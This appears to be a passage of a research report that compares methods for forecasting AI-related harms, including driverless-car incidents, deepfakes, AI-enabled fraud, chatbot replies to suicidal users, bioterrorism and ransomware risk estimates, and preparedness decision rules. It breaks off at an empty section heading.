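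To adjust for exposure, Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by the miles that companies reported to the state, which were available from December 2020 to November 2024. The database has 39 incidents from those four years, and the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat, but the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, from roughly 2.2 to 1.1.

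The decline is not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so a constant rate would often produce one as large. Dividing the incidents by California's reported miles is also rough, since some of the incidents happened outside the state. The reported miles peaked in August 2023 at 1.05 million a month, while the industry's national total rose from 44 million by mid-2023 to 145 million by May 2025. The state's figures probably leave out most paid robotaxi service because they come from reports on testing. If so, the true rate per mile fell faster than the calculated one.

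The paper's forecast for driverless-car incidents is a constant 0.8 a month from March 2025 to February 2026, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes negative counts, which are impossible, and the forecast doesn't account for mileage, which grew very fast in that period.

### What the expert reading added

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know the industry can learn more from the database than the statistical analysis revealed, and they tried this themselves. They excluded Teslas, which had human drivers, and focused on California. They assumed that companies don't make their cars more dangerous over time, so changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in miles driven. Then they read the reports for signs that a fleet had arrived or left.

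The conference abstract by Abraham and colleagues describes three events as boundaries that the statistics missed: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that marked Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

This was not a fair test, because no independent panel took part and nobody wrote down the dates before seeing the state's data or scored the reading. The 2016 event lies outside the period of comparison. The other two events come six months and two months after the state's change points of December 2021 and August 2023, respectively. The readers therefore found two of the five changes approximately, while the statistics matched two exactly. The two changes the readers found matter more for policy, but the readers also chose which changes to call important.

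This reading also assumes that companies never make their cars more dangerous, so it cannot detect a rise in danger. Abraham and colleagues accept that it identifies changes in where and how much the cars drove, not changes in risk. Even so, the text of a report contains facts that a count does not, such as who operated the car and whether that company still has cars on the road, and a forecaster can use them to estimate exposure.

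### Deepfakes, without a benchmark

The deepfake part of the same study covers 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody keeps a compulsory record of deepfakes or knows how many people make them, so Abraham and colleagues built a measure of exposure from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They took eight popular projects for swapping faces or cloning voices and added up their stars, which users award to projects they like. Each star's weight halves every 24 months because tools go out of date, and the measure runs from 10 to 100.

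They then fitted a negative binomial model to the monthly incidents:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × media attention + log(exposure)

Here t is time, and media attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". In the fitted model, an increase of one standard deviation in searches is associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

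The paper defines risk as the difference between the logarithms of the observed and expected counts. Change-point detection found a break in this difference in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, risk averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run level. The paper concludes that deepfakes moved from a dormant phase to an endemic one and have not gone back.

The database has about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month before July 2020 and 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, a 66-fold increase. This increase does not depend on the star count, but whether incidents rose faster than exposure depends on how the star count is scaled. If exposure can only run from 10 to 100, it can grow at most tenfold, and incidents per unit of exposure rise more than sixfold. On a scale from 1 to 100, exposure could grow a hundredfold, and incidents per unit of exposure would then fall. Nothing about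 deepfakes makes one scale more correct than the other.

Stars are also a weak measure of how many people fraudsters and harassers target. They come from people interested in code and don't cover commercial voice-cloning services. The list of eight projects dates from December 2025, so it contains the tools that turned out to be popular.

The break in March 2022 depends less on the star count because the model also includes a curve for time, which can absorb most of any smooth growth in exposure. Abraham and colleagues found a break with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, but its date varied between September 2021 and February 2022. All the change points in the main deepfake analysis also fall on multiples of five months, so an error of a few months is expected.

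Their explanation for the date does not work. They link March 2022 to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their own appendix they attribute an explosion in 2023 to Roop, and that is also when the raw counts surged.

Other choices in the analysis affect its conclusions:

- The model fits the data best with a dispersion of 0.5, but they used 1.5 because lower values left the gaps too smooth for the method to find change points.
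- With a lower penalty, the method divides the series into five segments instead of three. In the last of these, from February 2025, risk is back at 0.05 standard deviations above average, even though incidents were at their highest. The conclusion that risk never returned to its earlier level therefore depends on the number of segments.
- One set of rules labels the period after March 2022 "endemic mitigated" and another labels it "endemic unmitigated".

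The study also reports that a TikTok policy change in August 2020 reduced deepfake risk by 1.78 standard deviations, based on a comparison of the three months before and the three months after. The database had about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the comparison probably involves only one or two incidents and is weak evidence that platform rules work.

Using the same data, three standard models projected 8.8, 16.4 and 2.6 incidents a month for the year after September 2025. Their average, 9.3, is below the 13.2 a month at the end of the data. Abraham and colleagues recommend planning for several scenarios.

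### Fraud: asking the victims

A representative survey can count fraud victims whether or not they told anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports a survey of 5,173 American adults. Six per cent had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, which Gallup scales up to 15.1 million people, and another 4% said someone else in their household had. Respondents described only the household's most costly scam, and 12% of those scams involved AI or a deepfake, as far as they could tell. Ash's *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* dates the fieldwork to January and February 2026, so some people were recalling events a year old.

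Twelve per cent of 15.1 million is about 1.8 million victims of AI-related scams in a year, or 450,000 a quarter. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database gained 27 entries in the group Atherton labels scams, impersonation and fraud infrastructure. If the number of victims was about the same in 2026, the database gained one scam entry for about every 17,000 American victims. Its actual coverage of American victims is lower, because the 27 entries come from all over the world and only a handful describe individual Americans.

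The 1.8 million figure is rough. About 520 respondents described a scam, so the 12% comes from around 60 people, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3 million. The 12% also includes scams against other members of a household, while the 15.1 million covers only the respondents' own losses. Victims can also be wrong about whether AI was used, since they don't notice a good voice clone and may think an ordinary fake website was made with AI.

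### Victims, complaints and incidents

Suppose a fraud ring uses one deepfake advertisement to take money from 1,000 people. A complete survey would find 1,000 victims. At the rates Gallup found, about 100 of them would report to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and about 70 to federal law enforcement. Some would do both, so the agencies would hold about 170 reports from fewer people. The AI Incident Database would have one entry, or none if no journalist wrote about the scheme.

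The database contains entries of this kind. One of the 27 covers a network of investment scams that used 15,500 web domains, and another covers a platform linked to $75 million in criminal proceeds. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for deepfake investment scams against US residents and found 21 entries for 2025. They estimate that those entries represent between 23 and 970,166 victims.

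| Record | What one unit is | Total | Linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup survey, 2025 | An American adult who lost money to a scam | 15.1 million | About 1.8 million |
| FTC, 2025 | A report of fraud | About 3 million | None in the headline figures |
| FBI, 2025 | A complaint of internet crime | 1,008,597 | 22,364 |
| AI Incident Database, May–July 2026 | An event or campaign, anywhere in the world | 148 | 27 on scams |

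The FTC's total, taken from Crowdfund Insider's *US FTC Reports $15.9 Billion in Consumer Fraud Losses in Past Year* (2026), is twice what the survey implies, since a tenth of 15.1 million victims would be 1.5 million reports. A difference is expected because people also report scams in which they lost nothing, and other organisations pass on complaints. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* puts the number of data sources at nearly 180.

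The FTC added another 70 sources to that network in 2025, and its fraud reports rose by about 15%, from 2.6 million to 3 million, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). The new sources could account for some or all of that increase. Complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center also rose 17%, from 859,532 to 1,008,597, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Neither figure alone is enough to tell whether there was more fraud or more reporting.

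The definition of a victim matters as much. Gallup counts people deceived into losing money and leaves out most identity theft and card fraud. By that definition, 24% of American adults have been victims at some point in their lives. AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans, also counted people whose personal information criminals had obtained and misused, and found 38%.

### Who complains, and how AI gets into a complaint

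Victims are much more likely to report a scam to the federal government when they lose more money. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of larger ones. These percentages are rough because only 59 respondents had reported to either. Still, this pattern makes a power law fitted to reported losses exaggerate the proportion of large events.

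The size of victims' losses also affects how to estimate the number of victims from complaints. The FBI received about 62,000 complaints in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment scams, a type it associates with AI-generated media. Mengesha and colleagues estimated about 1.24 million victims, using older surveys in which 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a business bureau. But losses in the cryptocurrency scams averaged well over $100,000. If 20% of victims with large losses complain to a federal agency, there could be as few as 310,000 victims, a quarter of that estimate.

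The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). It counted 22,364 complaints that contained references to AI, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* explains. That is 2.2% of all complaints, far below Gallup's 12%.

One reason is that Gallup asked every respondent whether the scam had involved AI, while a complaint counts only if it mentions AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI thinks its AI count may be too low. The count could also include some cases that don't belong, since a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" platform mentions AI even if the fraudsters never used any.

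So far, the FBI's AI category and Gallup's survey each have only one year of data, so neither shows a trend. A second survey would help, but with around 60 AI-related cases in each year, it could detect only a change of more than about a third. The database is no more sensitive. A 20% rise in AI-related scams would mean some 90,000 more American victims a quarter but, with steady reporting, only about five more entries on top of 27, which is about how much a count of that size typically varies by chance.

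Banks probably hold the most complete records of scams. Of the scams described to Gallup, 55% were reported to a bank or other financial institution and 18% to state or local police. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) cites another survey that also found victims much more likely to contact financial institutions. A bank's records would support a forecast of AI-enabled fraud only if its staff asked each customer the same question about AI every year.

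### Separating harm from exposure

When no benchmark exists, an analyst can try to estimate harm and exposure separately and see which is growing faster. Mengesha and colleagues use this method, starting with a narrow question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to be counted, and the timeframe (SORT). For voice-clone fraud, the question might be how many of the US adults who received a cloned call in a given year lost money.

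The analyst looks for the best available evidence on harm and on exposure in two periods. The best source is an official record that measures the quantity directly. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those aren't enough, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains.

The trends in exposure and in the harm rate together place the harm in one of four categories:

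| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

An escalating harm needs an urgent response. A mitigating one needs continued monitoring, because total harm may still be growing. A concentrating harm affects fewer people but harms them more severely, so it needs targeted protection. The category shows the direction of change but not its size, and because it compares only two periods, it can't show a spike and recovery within one of them.

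Because the method compares trends, it can use a source that misses some events, as long as the proportion missed is the same in both periods. The FTC's complaint records may not meet that condition, because the number of sources contributing to them is growing.

Driverless cars are the easiest case to check. Federal crash reports show 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that autonomous vehicles drove 57 million miles in the United States in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Their 2025 figure averages two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either estimate alone gives a rate of 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 rate. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. This is much stronger evidence of a falling rate than the 39 media-reported incidents over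 California's test miles.

### The self-harm chatbot case

Mengesha and colleagues used this method to estimate that, between 2024 and 2025, chatbots became less harmful per conversation to US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The researchers first searched the incident databases. Their rules require at least three matches in each period before an analyst may infer a trend from a database. The AI Incident Database had only two for 2024, so an analyst could not infer a trend from it alone. The OECD's monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories about general patterns left only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so most of the apparent tenfold rise came from entries that were not separate cases.

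They then built estimates from partial sources, in this order:

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to all chatbots to get the number of such conversations in each month.
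3. From OpenAI's tests of successive models they estimated the share of undesirable replies: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.
4. They multiplied the conversations in each month by the share of undesirable replies to get the number of harmful ones.

By these estimates, exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of 1.7, which puts the case in the mitigating category. They gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random sets of values within these ranges and classified each one, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat.

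The harm rate falls in about 82% of such draws and rises in about 14%. The method takes the difference, about 68%, as the weight that the evidence can support, and divides it between the mitigating and escalating categories in proportion to those percentages. This gives 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

The calculation treats the four estimates as independent, but the harm figures are the exposure figures multiplied by the share of bad replies. Any error in the number of users therefore cancels out of the harm rate, leaving the share as the only source of error. If the share were known to within a factor of 1.5 in each year, the weight on mitigating would be about 94%.

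But the 60% share comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the calculation applies it to every chatbot. The tests used difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. If other companies' chatbots improved less, the harm rate fell less than the calculation assumes. Mengesha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's market share was shrinking, from around 80% to 60%, which makes it riskier to apply its results to every chatbot in the second year. They also note that most of the prominent suicide cases involved teenagers, and that chatbots that play a character are popular with them. A separate estimate for teenagers might put them in a different category.

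### When the method gives no answer

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the cases closest to AI-enabled crime. For deepfake investment scams, they used the FBI's count of complaints about all investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only around 4,400 of the 2025 complaints referred to AI, and there is no matching figure for 2024. To measure exposure, they needed the number of scam attempts, including failed ones, but found only security companies' claims of very large increases. They suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they treat this as a guess and leave the case unclassified.

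Data on cyberattacks against large financial companies were even more limited. In the data that Verizon, a telecoms company, collects from investigators, breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall mostly reflects chance and changes in who contributes data. No source separates out attacks that used AI, so they assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now use it. Under that assumption, the trend in AI-enabled breaches would be the same as the trend in all breaches.

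## Estimates built from attempts, success and severity

For some of the harms that planners fear most, there is no record to extrapolate or to check. No terrorist has yet used AI to kill thousands of people. Analysts estimate the risk of such an event by splitting it into parts that they know something about and multiplying them:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average severity of a success

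Estimating attempts, success and severity separately helps because failed attempts are more common than successes. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop without killing anybody. That attack would not appear in a list of deadly attacks, but it counts towards the rate at which groups try.

Suppose there has historically been one attempted biological attack every five years, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. These invented figures give 0.2 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 200 expected deaths a year. The analyst then estimates how AI changes each factor. If AI raises attempts by half, doubles the chance of success and leaves severity unchanged, expected harm triples to 600 deaths a year. Nearly every year would still pass without a death, because a successful attack would occur about once every 167 years instead of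 once every 500.

### Smaller conflicts and AI-assisted terrorism

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) use this formula in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* to ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers will make catastrophic terrorism more harmful as AI improves. They rate the chance that each factor will rise, without estimating the factor's value. Their ratings follow the scale British intelligence analysts use, on which "unlikely" means 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely or probable" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%.

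| Pathway | Attempts rise | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters bring skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

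The evidence for the skills pathway is that fighters learn things in war zones that they can't download, such as how to get a drone past jamming. Members of Latin American drug cartels reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to train on drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, but that rise came before the reported infiltration, and only human skills have spread so far.

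Several attackers in 2025 used AI tools to plan their attacks, including the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas. Kempkey and colleagues find little evidence that AI made these attacks more effective. They also know of no case in which AI enabled groups to cooperate that could not have done so before, which is why confidence in the last row is low.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that, overall, more of these conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Their ratings cover only the direction of each change, so multiplying them cannot give an estimate of harm. For example, an 85% chance that the success rate will rise is compatible with a rise from 10% to 10.1% or from 10% to 40%. All the ratings also assume that armed groups get access to capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues warn that the spread of AI drives several pathways at once, so adding the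 pathways together may count it more than once.

### Asking experts about epidemics

When there is no precedent to draw on, analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already estimates power plant risks this way.

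For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Because the question sets a minimum death toll, forecasters did not estimate severity separately, and each answer combines the chances of an attempt and of its success in one probability.

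| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. By the experts' answers, the risk should then have been nearer 1.5% than 0.3%. But when the institute later surveyed 77 people, mostly about a laboratory trial, their median estimate for a similar outbreak was again 0.3%. The panels were different, and the later question also included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the contrast suggests that people's forecasts of the risk if AI gained a capability are a poor guide to their forecasts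 once AI has that capability.

The trial was a rare chance to score such a panel's forecasts. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All had internet access, and half also had language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts the panel made before any of its members knew the results.

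| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual share who completed all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five people and four people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI. But a 95% interval around the 5.2% reaches only about 13%, far below the median forecast of 27%. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Experts had therefore expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did, and had overestimated how well novices would do with AI in a laboratory. Because these errors run in opposite directions, there is no simple correction for the next forecast. The trial also used models well behind current ones.

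After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The panel put the risk at 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the novices' success rate fivefold, to 25%.

### Medians, means and the limits of scoring

A quarter of the 77 forecasters put the annual outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, or one outbreak every 20,000 years. Another quarter put it at 1% or more, or at least one every century. The median doesn't show that spread, and it differs from the mean, which determines expected harm. If five experts said 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median would be 0.3% and the mean 2.3%. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows more of the uncertainty by giving low, middle and high estimates of yearly deaths from epidemics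 started by lone attackers, alongside the estimates of 11 reviewers.

Estimates also depend on how the question is worded, so the following figures are not interchangeable. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. A constant chance of about 4% a year would produce the experts' 62%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but in that study a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms.

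Events this rare provide almost no evidence about whose forecast was right. Ten years without an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely if the true risk were 0.3% a year as if it were 1.5%. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Forecasters can score only the intermediate questions, such as the results of laboratory trials, and hope that skill on those carries over to forecasting the epidemics themselves.

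### A model of ransomware attacks

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to estimate some of the factors from data. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models built for the non-profit SaferAI, each covering one kind of attacker, target and method. The models split the number of attempts into the number of groups and the attempts per group, and split success into steps such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and encrypting files.

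Their worked case is ransomware against small companies by skilled criminal groups of about ten people. Without AI, the estimate is

10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

An attack can fail at any of nine steps, and the 6.4% is the product of the success rates at those steps. The average step therefore succeeds about 74% of the time. If AI raised every step's success rate to 80%, the chance of overall success would double to 13%.

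Estimating a factor that looks simple, such as the number of attempts, can take a lot of judgement. A calculation from staff time gave 150. Dividing recorded successes per criminal by an assumed success rate gave 350, and assuming that a group needs about one paid ransom a month gave 400. Murray and colleagues settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

That choice implies about 13 successes a year per group, while the recorded three or four successes per person imply 35. The higher number is not obviously better, because scaling it up to the roughly 3,000 people in the trade would put ransom payments at about $1.7 billion a year, twice the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. The lower number gives about $600 million.

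To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The process ran as follows:

1. For each uncertain factor, the expert imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve a given hacking test, and then harder ones.
2. The expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay between them.
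3. The group discussed its disagreements in a workshop that superforecasters led, and everybody answered again.
4. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times.

Drawing from one expert at a time keeps each person's views together and carries the disagreement into the final range. It took eight weeks and $10,000 for this one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts. They also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware case, with these results for the best AI of late 2025:

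| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |
| Total yearly loss, including ransoms | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |

The figures in the middle column don't multiply to its total because each distribution is skewed. The top of the range for the total is about 200 times the bottom. If AI could solve every task in the two tests, the range would be $30 million to $2.9 billion. Models have improved enough since 2025 that this range is probably now the better estimate.

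The human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts estimated that AI would reduce the risk, partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the tail of large losses and lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the figures directly for decisions. SaferAI's later account, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, adds that nobody has yet checked the models against real incidents. The group is now extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks.

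### Layers of defence

Defenders affect the estimate mainly by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds. AI could let attackers make vastly more attempts, each different from the last. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) shows that whether any get through depends on how many independent layers of defense they must pass.

If an attacker must beat n layers, and each fails with probability p, one attempt succeeds with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

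L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L is small, this is close to N × p^n. Lohn's example has ten layers that each fail 43% of the time. One attempt then gets through with probability 0.43^10, or about 1 in 4,600, and five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of a breach. Each extra layer offsets a 2.3-fold increase in attempts. Keeping the chance at 0.1% against a million attempts, 200,000 times as many, takes about 25 layers. The defender could instead keep ten layers and improve each until it fails 13% of the time.

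For a small company, 25 layers is a lot, and Lohn notes that each one can slow down or annoy employees. The larger difficulty is that the layers must fail independently. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 bypasses all of them, perhaps because it fools an administrator who can switch them off. A thousand attempts then have a 63% chance of causing at least one breach, and a million are almost certain to cause one, however many layers there are.

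Extra attempts add little when all the layers share a flaw. If there is a 0.1% chance that such a flaw exists this year, the chance of a breach is at least 0.1% even against a handful of attempts, and only a layer without the flaw would reduce that risk. Lohn describes today's mass attacks on a single target in much this way, since they repeat one technique and tend to all fail or all succeed.

Attackers who learn are harder to stop. If a layer stays broken once someone has beaten it, the expected number of failed attempts before a breach is only

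n(1 − p)/p

which is about 13 for the ten weak layers, compared with about 4,600 when every attempt starts afresh. The defender then has to notice the attacker in time. In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. An attempt beats a given layer 5% of the time, and the defender detects each attempt 5% of the time, then expels the attacker and repairs the layers. The chance that anyone gets through is just under 5%. With 30 layers it falls to about 1 in 50 million.

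### When the factors move together

Multiplying attempts, success rate and severity is exact only if severity means the average over successful attacks and changing one factor doesn't change the others. Suppose a country faces ten attempted attacks a year. Nine come from amateurs, who succeed 1% of the time and kill 10 people when they do. One comes from a trained group, which succeeds half the time and kills 1,000 people when it does. Expected deaths are about 501 a year, nearly all from the trained group.

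If a chatbot triples the number of amateurs, attempts rise from 10 to 28 but expected deaths rise only to 503. An analyst who multiplied attempts by 2.8 and held the other factors constant would forecast about 1,400. If the chatbot also made the amateurs as capable as the trained group, expected deaths would be 14,000. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI mainly adds attackers or mainly makes them more capable, and an estimate of the average success rate can easily make it hard to tell these effects apart.

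Making more attempts can also lower the chance of success. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models a phishing campaign against one organisation, in which each message has a 3% chance of fooling somebody and about a 2.5% chance of raising the alarm. The attacker's chance of getting in unnoticed peaks at 28% with 26 messages and falls to 8% with 100. If the messages were as good as those a skilled human writes for a particular victim, the best chance would rise to 84%, with only nine messages. If the organisation's software could also detect a quarter of these messages, the best chance would fall back to 28%.

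A commenter on SaferAI's description of its model argued that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defenders would spend more if losses grew, whereas the model treats its factors separately and keeps defences fixed. The commenter preferred to ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be picturing different scenarios. It accepted that this advantage could disappear when the model combines the answers, and it has not yet tested the two approaches against each other.

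Errors in the factors can also be correlated. The total in the ransomware table has a 200-fold range, which is almost exactly what independent errors in its four factors would produce. If one mistaken belief, such as one about how useful AI is to criminals, pushed all four factors in the same direction, the range would be closer to 29,000-fold.

### Where extrapolation gives a different answer

Extrapolation from past counts needs a stable process and steady reporting, while an estimate from factors needs an analyst who has listed the right pathways and experts who can judge each step. Past counts already reflect defenders' responses so far, which SaferAI's model leaves out, but they can't reflect an ability that attackers have only just gained.

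The two approaches can disagree widely about the same kind of event. Extrapolating the power law for terrorist attacks to 100,000 deaths, with about 166 attacks a year that kill ten or more, gives a yearly chance of 0.26% at an exponent of 2.2, 0.04% at 2.4 and 0.007% at 2.6. The experts' 0.3% is above all three, partly because it includes accidental releases from laboratories. The power law is also based mostly on attacks with bombs and guns, whose effects can't pass from one victim to the next, so the experts' figure is more credible in this case, despite the spread in their estimates.

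The ransomware model also conflicts with recorded counts. Its baseline is 128 successful attacks a year on small companies by ten groups, and its AI scenarios assume that all ten use AI. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 operations of all kinds for 2025, including failures. Either few criminals were using AI as fully as those scenarios assume, or most of their attacks never reached the tracker. A forecast extrapolated from the 80 would cover only publicized operations, while the 128 depends on figures of ten groups and 200 attempts that nobody has counted.

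## How forecasts could guide preparedness

A forecast that is wrong by a factor of two can still be good enough to act on, because many decisions depend only on whether a probability or count exceeds some threshold. If planners work out that threshold first, they will know how accurate the forecast has to be.

### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule for deciding when a warning justifies action. Preparing costs C whether or not the event happens, and it avoids a loss of L if the event does happen. If the probability of the event is p, staying unprepared costs p × L on average, so preparing is worthwhile when

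p > C / L

Suppose a bank fears a wave of calls from fraudsters who clone its customers' voices, and forecasters put the chance of one next year between 10% and 60%. The bank is considering two measures, either of which would prevent $10 million of losses.

A standby contract for extra call-centre staff costs $200,000, which gives a threshold of 2%. Even the lowest estimate is five times that, so the bank should sign, and a better forecast would not change that decision.

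A new system for checking callers' identities costs $3 million, and the bank should buy it only if the probability of an incident is above 30%. The forecast doesn't settle the decision because the probability could be 10% or 60%. If the two figures are equally likely to be right, the average is 35%, which is slightly above the threshold, so the bank should buy the system. It would spend $3 million in either case. If it knew which figure was right, it would buy only at 60%, and its average cost, including expected losses, would fall to $2 million. A forecast that identified the right figure would be worth up to $1 million.

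The rule should use the mean probability, which can be far from the median. If a panel's median estimate is 0.3% and its mean is 2.3%, a measure costing 1% of the loss fails the rule on the median but passes on the mean. An organisation that the loss could bankrupt should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.

### Staffing a regulator or fraud unit

A manager can apply the same rule to one post at a time. Suppose an investigator handles 100 cases a year, costs $120,000, and saves victims $480,000 when there is enough work. The next post is worth filling if the chance that it will be fully occupied exceeds 25%. With a forecast of 1,000 cases, the number to hire depends on how much the underlying rate swings from year to year:

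| Typical swing in the rate | 90% prediction interval | Investigators to hire |
|---|---|---|
| None (Poisson) | 950–1,050 | 10 |
| 20% | 700–1,350 | 11 |
| 40% | 450–1,750 | 12 |

The interval becomes 13 times as wide, but the unit hires only two more people.

Reporting bias affects staffing less than it affects other preparedness decisions. A fraud unit works on the complaints it receives, so a rise in complaints creates work even if it comes entirely from better reporting.

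The number of reports can be a poor measure of the work they create. Cebrian and colleagues, who expect AI supervisors to receive more reports than they can handle, simulated a supervisor that gets 25 reports a month from the public, 12 from organised crowdsourcing and 5 from experts. They assumed that expert reports are more complex, and with their settings an expert's report takes about five times as much work as one from the public. Experts therefore send 12% of the reports but create over a third of the work.

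One study compared four ways of choosing which risks to handle: in order of arrival, at random, by priority, and by priority with a balance across types of risk. The two priority-based methods dealt better with high-impact risks, especially those that experts reported, but could neglect problems that ordinary users noticed. This is partly because the study's set-up puts potential damage in expert reports on a scale five times larger than in public reports.

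### Security spending when attacks cluster

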